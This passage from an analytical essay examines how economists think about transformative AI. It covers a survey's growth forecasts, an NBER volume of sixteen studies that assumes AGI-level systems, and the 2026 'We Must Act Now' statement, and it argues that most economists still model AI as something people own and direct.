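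Economists still disagree about capability. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. That disagreement has little effect on the calculation because most of them think the scenario would make little difference to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 25 per cent, and both expect growth of 3.5 per cent with it and 2.5 per cent without it. Their average forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If both expected 30 per cent growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 5.5 points.

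The dates also matter. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth question covers the five years before 2030, when the most capable systems might not exist yet, and the later one covers 2045 to 2049. Two economists who agree about the AI of 2030 may disagree about the AI of 2045, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues similarly note that two people picturing rapid progress may have different robots in mind, though they think this had a limited effect because respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent.

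So the survey is weaker evidence against Cunningham than the 98 to 2 result implies. It does show that describing very capable AI to economists isn't enough to make them forecast an explosion. A separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the main survey's respondents had, yet its economic forecasts were nearly the same. If doubts about capability were the main obstacle, the two groups' forecasts should have differed more.

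### Agents with human owners

In one example from the rapid scenario, an AI agent writes a prizewinning novel, adapts it for film and negotiates both contracts, while its "sibling agents" run the publishing company and the film studio with the skill of highly competent chief executives. The scenarios cover five abilities: agency, research, problem-solving, creativity and robotics.

These agents work for people, however. Humans still set the "high-level vision" in the scenario, and no AI in it owns the studio, keeps the profits or wants something its owners don't. The questions about outcomes also leave out AIs as owners. They measure inequality by the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households, which economists expect to rise from 71 per cent in 2023 to 80 per cent by 2050 if progress is rapid. That figure could stay at 80 per cent even if AIs came to own half of everything,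 because it covers only wealth held by households.

The instructions let respondents who thought that human economic activity might cease enter a growth rate of −100 per cent, but respondents had no way to report an economy that keeps growing without people, like Korinek's 400 machines producing 400 units for one another. The survey is therefore good evidence about what economists expect from capable agents under human ownership, but it provides none about whether they would accept the idea of AIs as owners or consumers.

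### Economists who assume AGI

Since 2025, some economists have tried to get their colleagues to assume that powerful AI will arrive instead of debating whether it will. The research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues sets out nine challenges: growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, economic rivalry between countries, the spread of information, safety risks, people's well-being and the transition itself. Decision-making power and safety risks could include AIs that act on their own, but the agenda as a whole is closer to treating AI as a tool. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises it as three kinds of effect: on how people create new ideas, on how firms and markets organise production, and on how far AI replaces or assists human labour. The published version appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, so it isn't evidence that it has become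 easier to publish such work in economics journals.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek also edited *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The studies were presented at a conference in September 2025. In their introduction, the editors write that the organisers asked everyone there to "suspend disbelief" and assume millions of AI systems at least as able as the world's brightest people, working 10 to 100 times as fast.

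The invited volume was close to an experiment on whether economists' training makes AGI unthinkable, because the assignment removed doubts about capability and the invitations avoided the usual route through journals. If training were the obstacle, the contributors should have struggled, but several reached drastic conclusions. In Restrepo's analysis, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would overturn one of the best-known arguments in economics. Charles Jones asks how much to spend on reducing existential risk. However, the organisers presumably invited people who were willing to try, so the volume shows that economists can reason about AGI, but not that most would do so unprompted.

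Far fewer of the studies treat AIs as economic actors. In the editors' summaries, only two of the sixteen put AI agents at the centre. One is Hadfield and Koh's survey. In the other, Shahidi and colleagues ask what happens to firms and markets when AI agents bring transaction costs close to zero, and whether it matters if the agents answer to their users or to a platform. Korinek and Lockwood's study partly qualifies, because one of its tax models includes an AI that owns capital and has its own goals.

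Elsewhere in the volume, AI is mostly something people deploy or sell. In the opening study, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, AI supplies "genius on demand", but managers are slow to reorganise work to use it. Athey and Morton treat AI as a product that a few powerful companies export, which can leave workers in importing countries with fewer jobs and higher prices.

Two or three out of sixteen does not prove a blind spot. The organisers asked each author to apply the assumption to a particular area, and a study of which American office workers could find new jobs can be done without giving AI goals. But Byrnes's diagnosis holds up best here, because most economists who accept that AI will be able to do everything still model it as something people own and direct.

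### "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham later organised a public statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories say AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They call for research, and for incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

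Acemoglu and Tyler Cowen both signed, though Byrnes had used them as examples of economists who failed to take AGI seriously. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the list was approaching 2,000 names within days. The signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time, so some of them had a professional interest in the subject.

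The 2,000 signatories were not necessarily forecasting an explosion. Axios attributes the broad agreement to wording that was "tight and vague", and the words "may" and "could" commit signatories to little. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance could sign without changing that estimate. The economist John Cochrane still refused to sign, objecting that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and that nobody had needed to steer the steam engine.

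Acemoglu no longer treats AI as a modest aid to a few tasks. He now describes the pursuit of AGI as in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and he wants to redirect the technology so that it complements workers. He thinks governments must direct it, while Cochrane thinks they would do so badly, but both have in mind a technology that people control.
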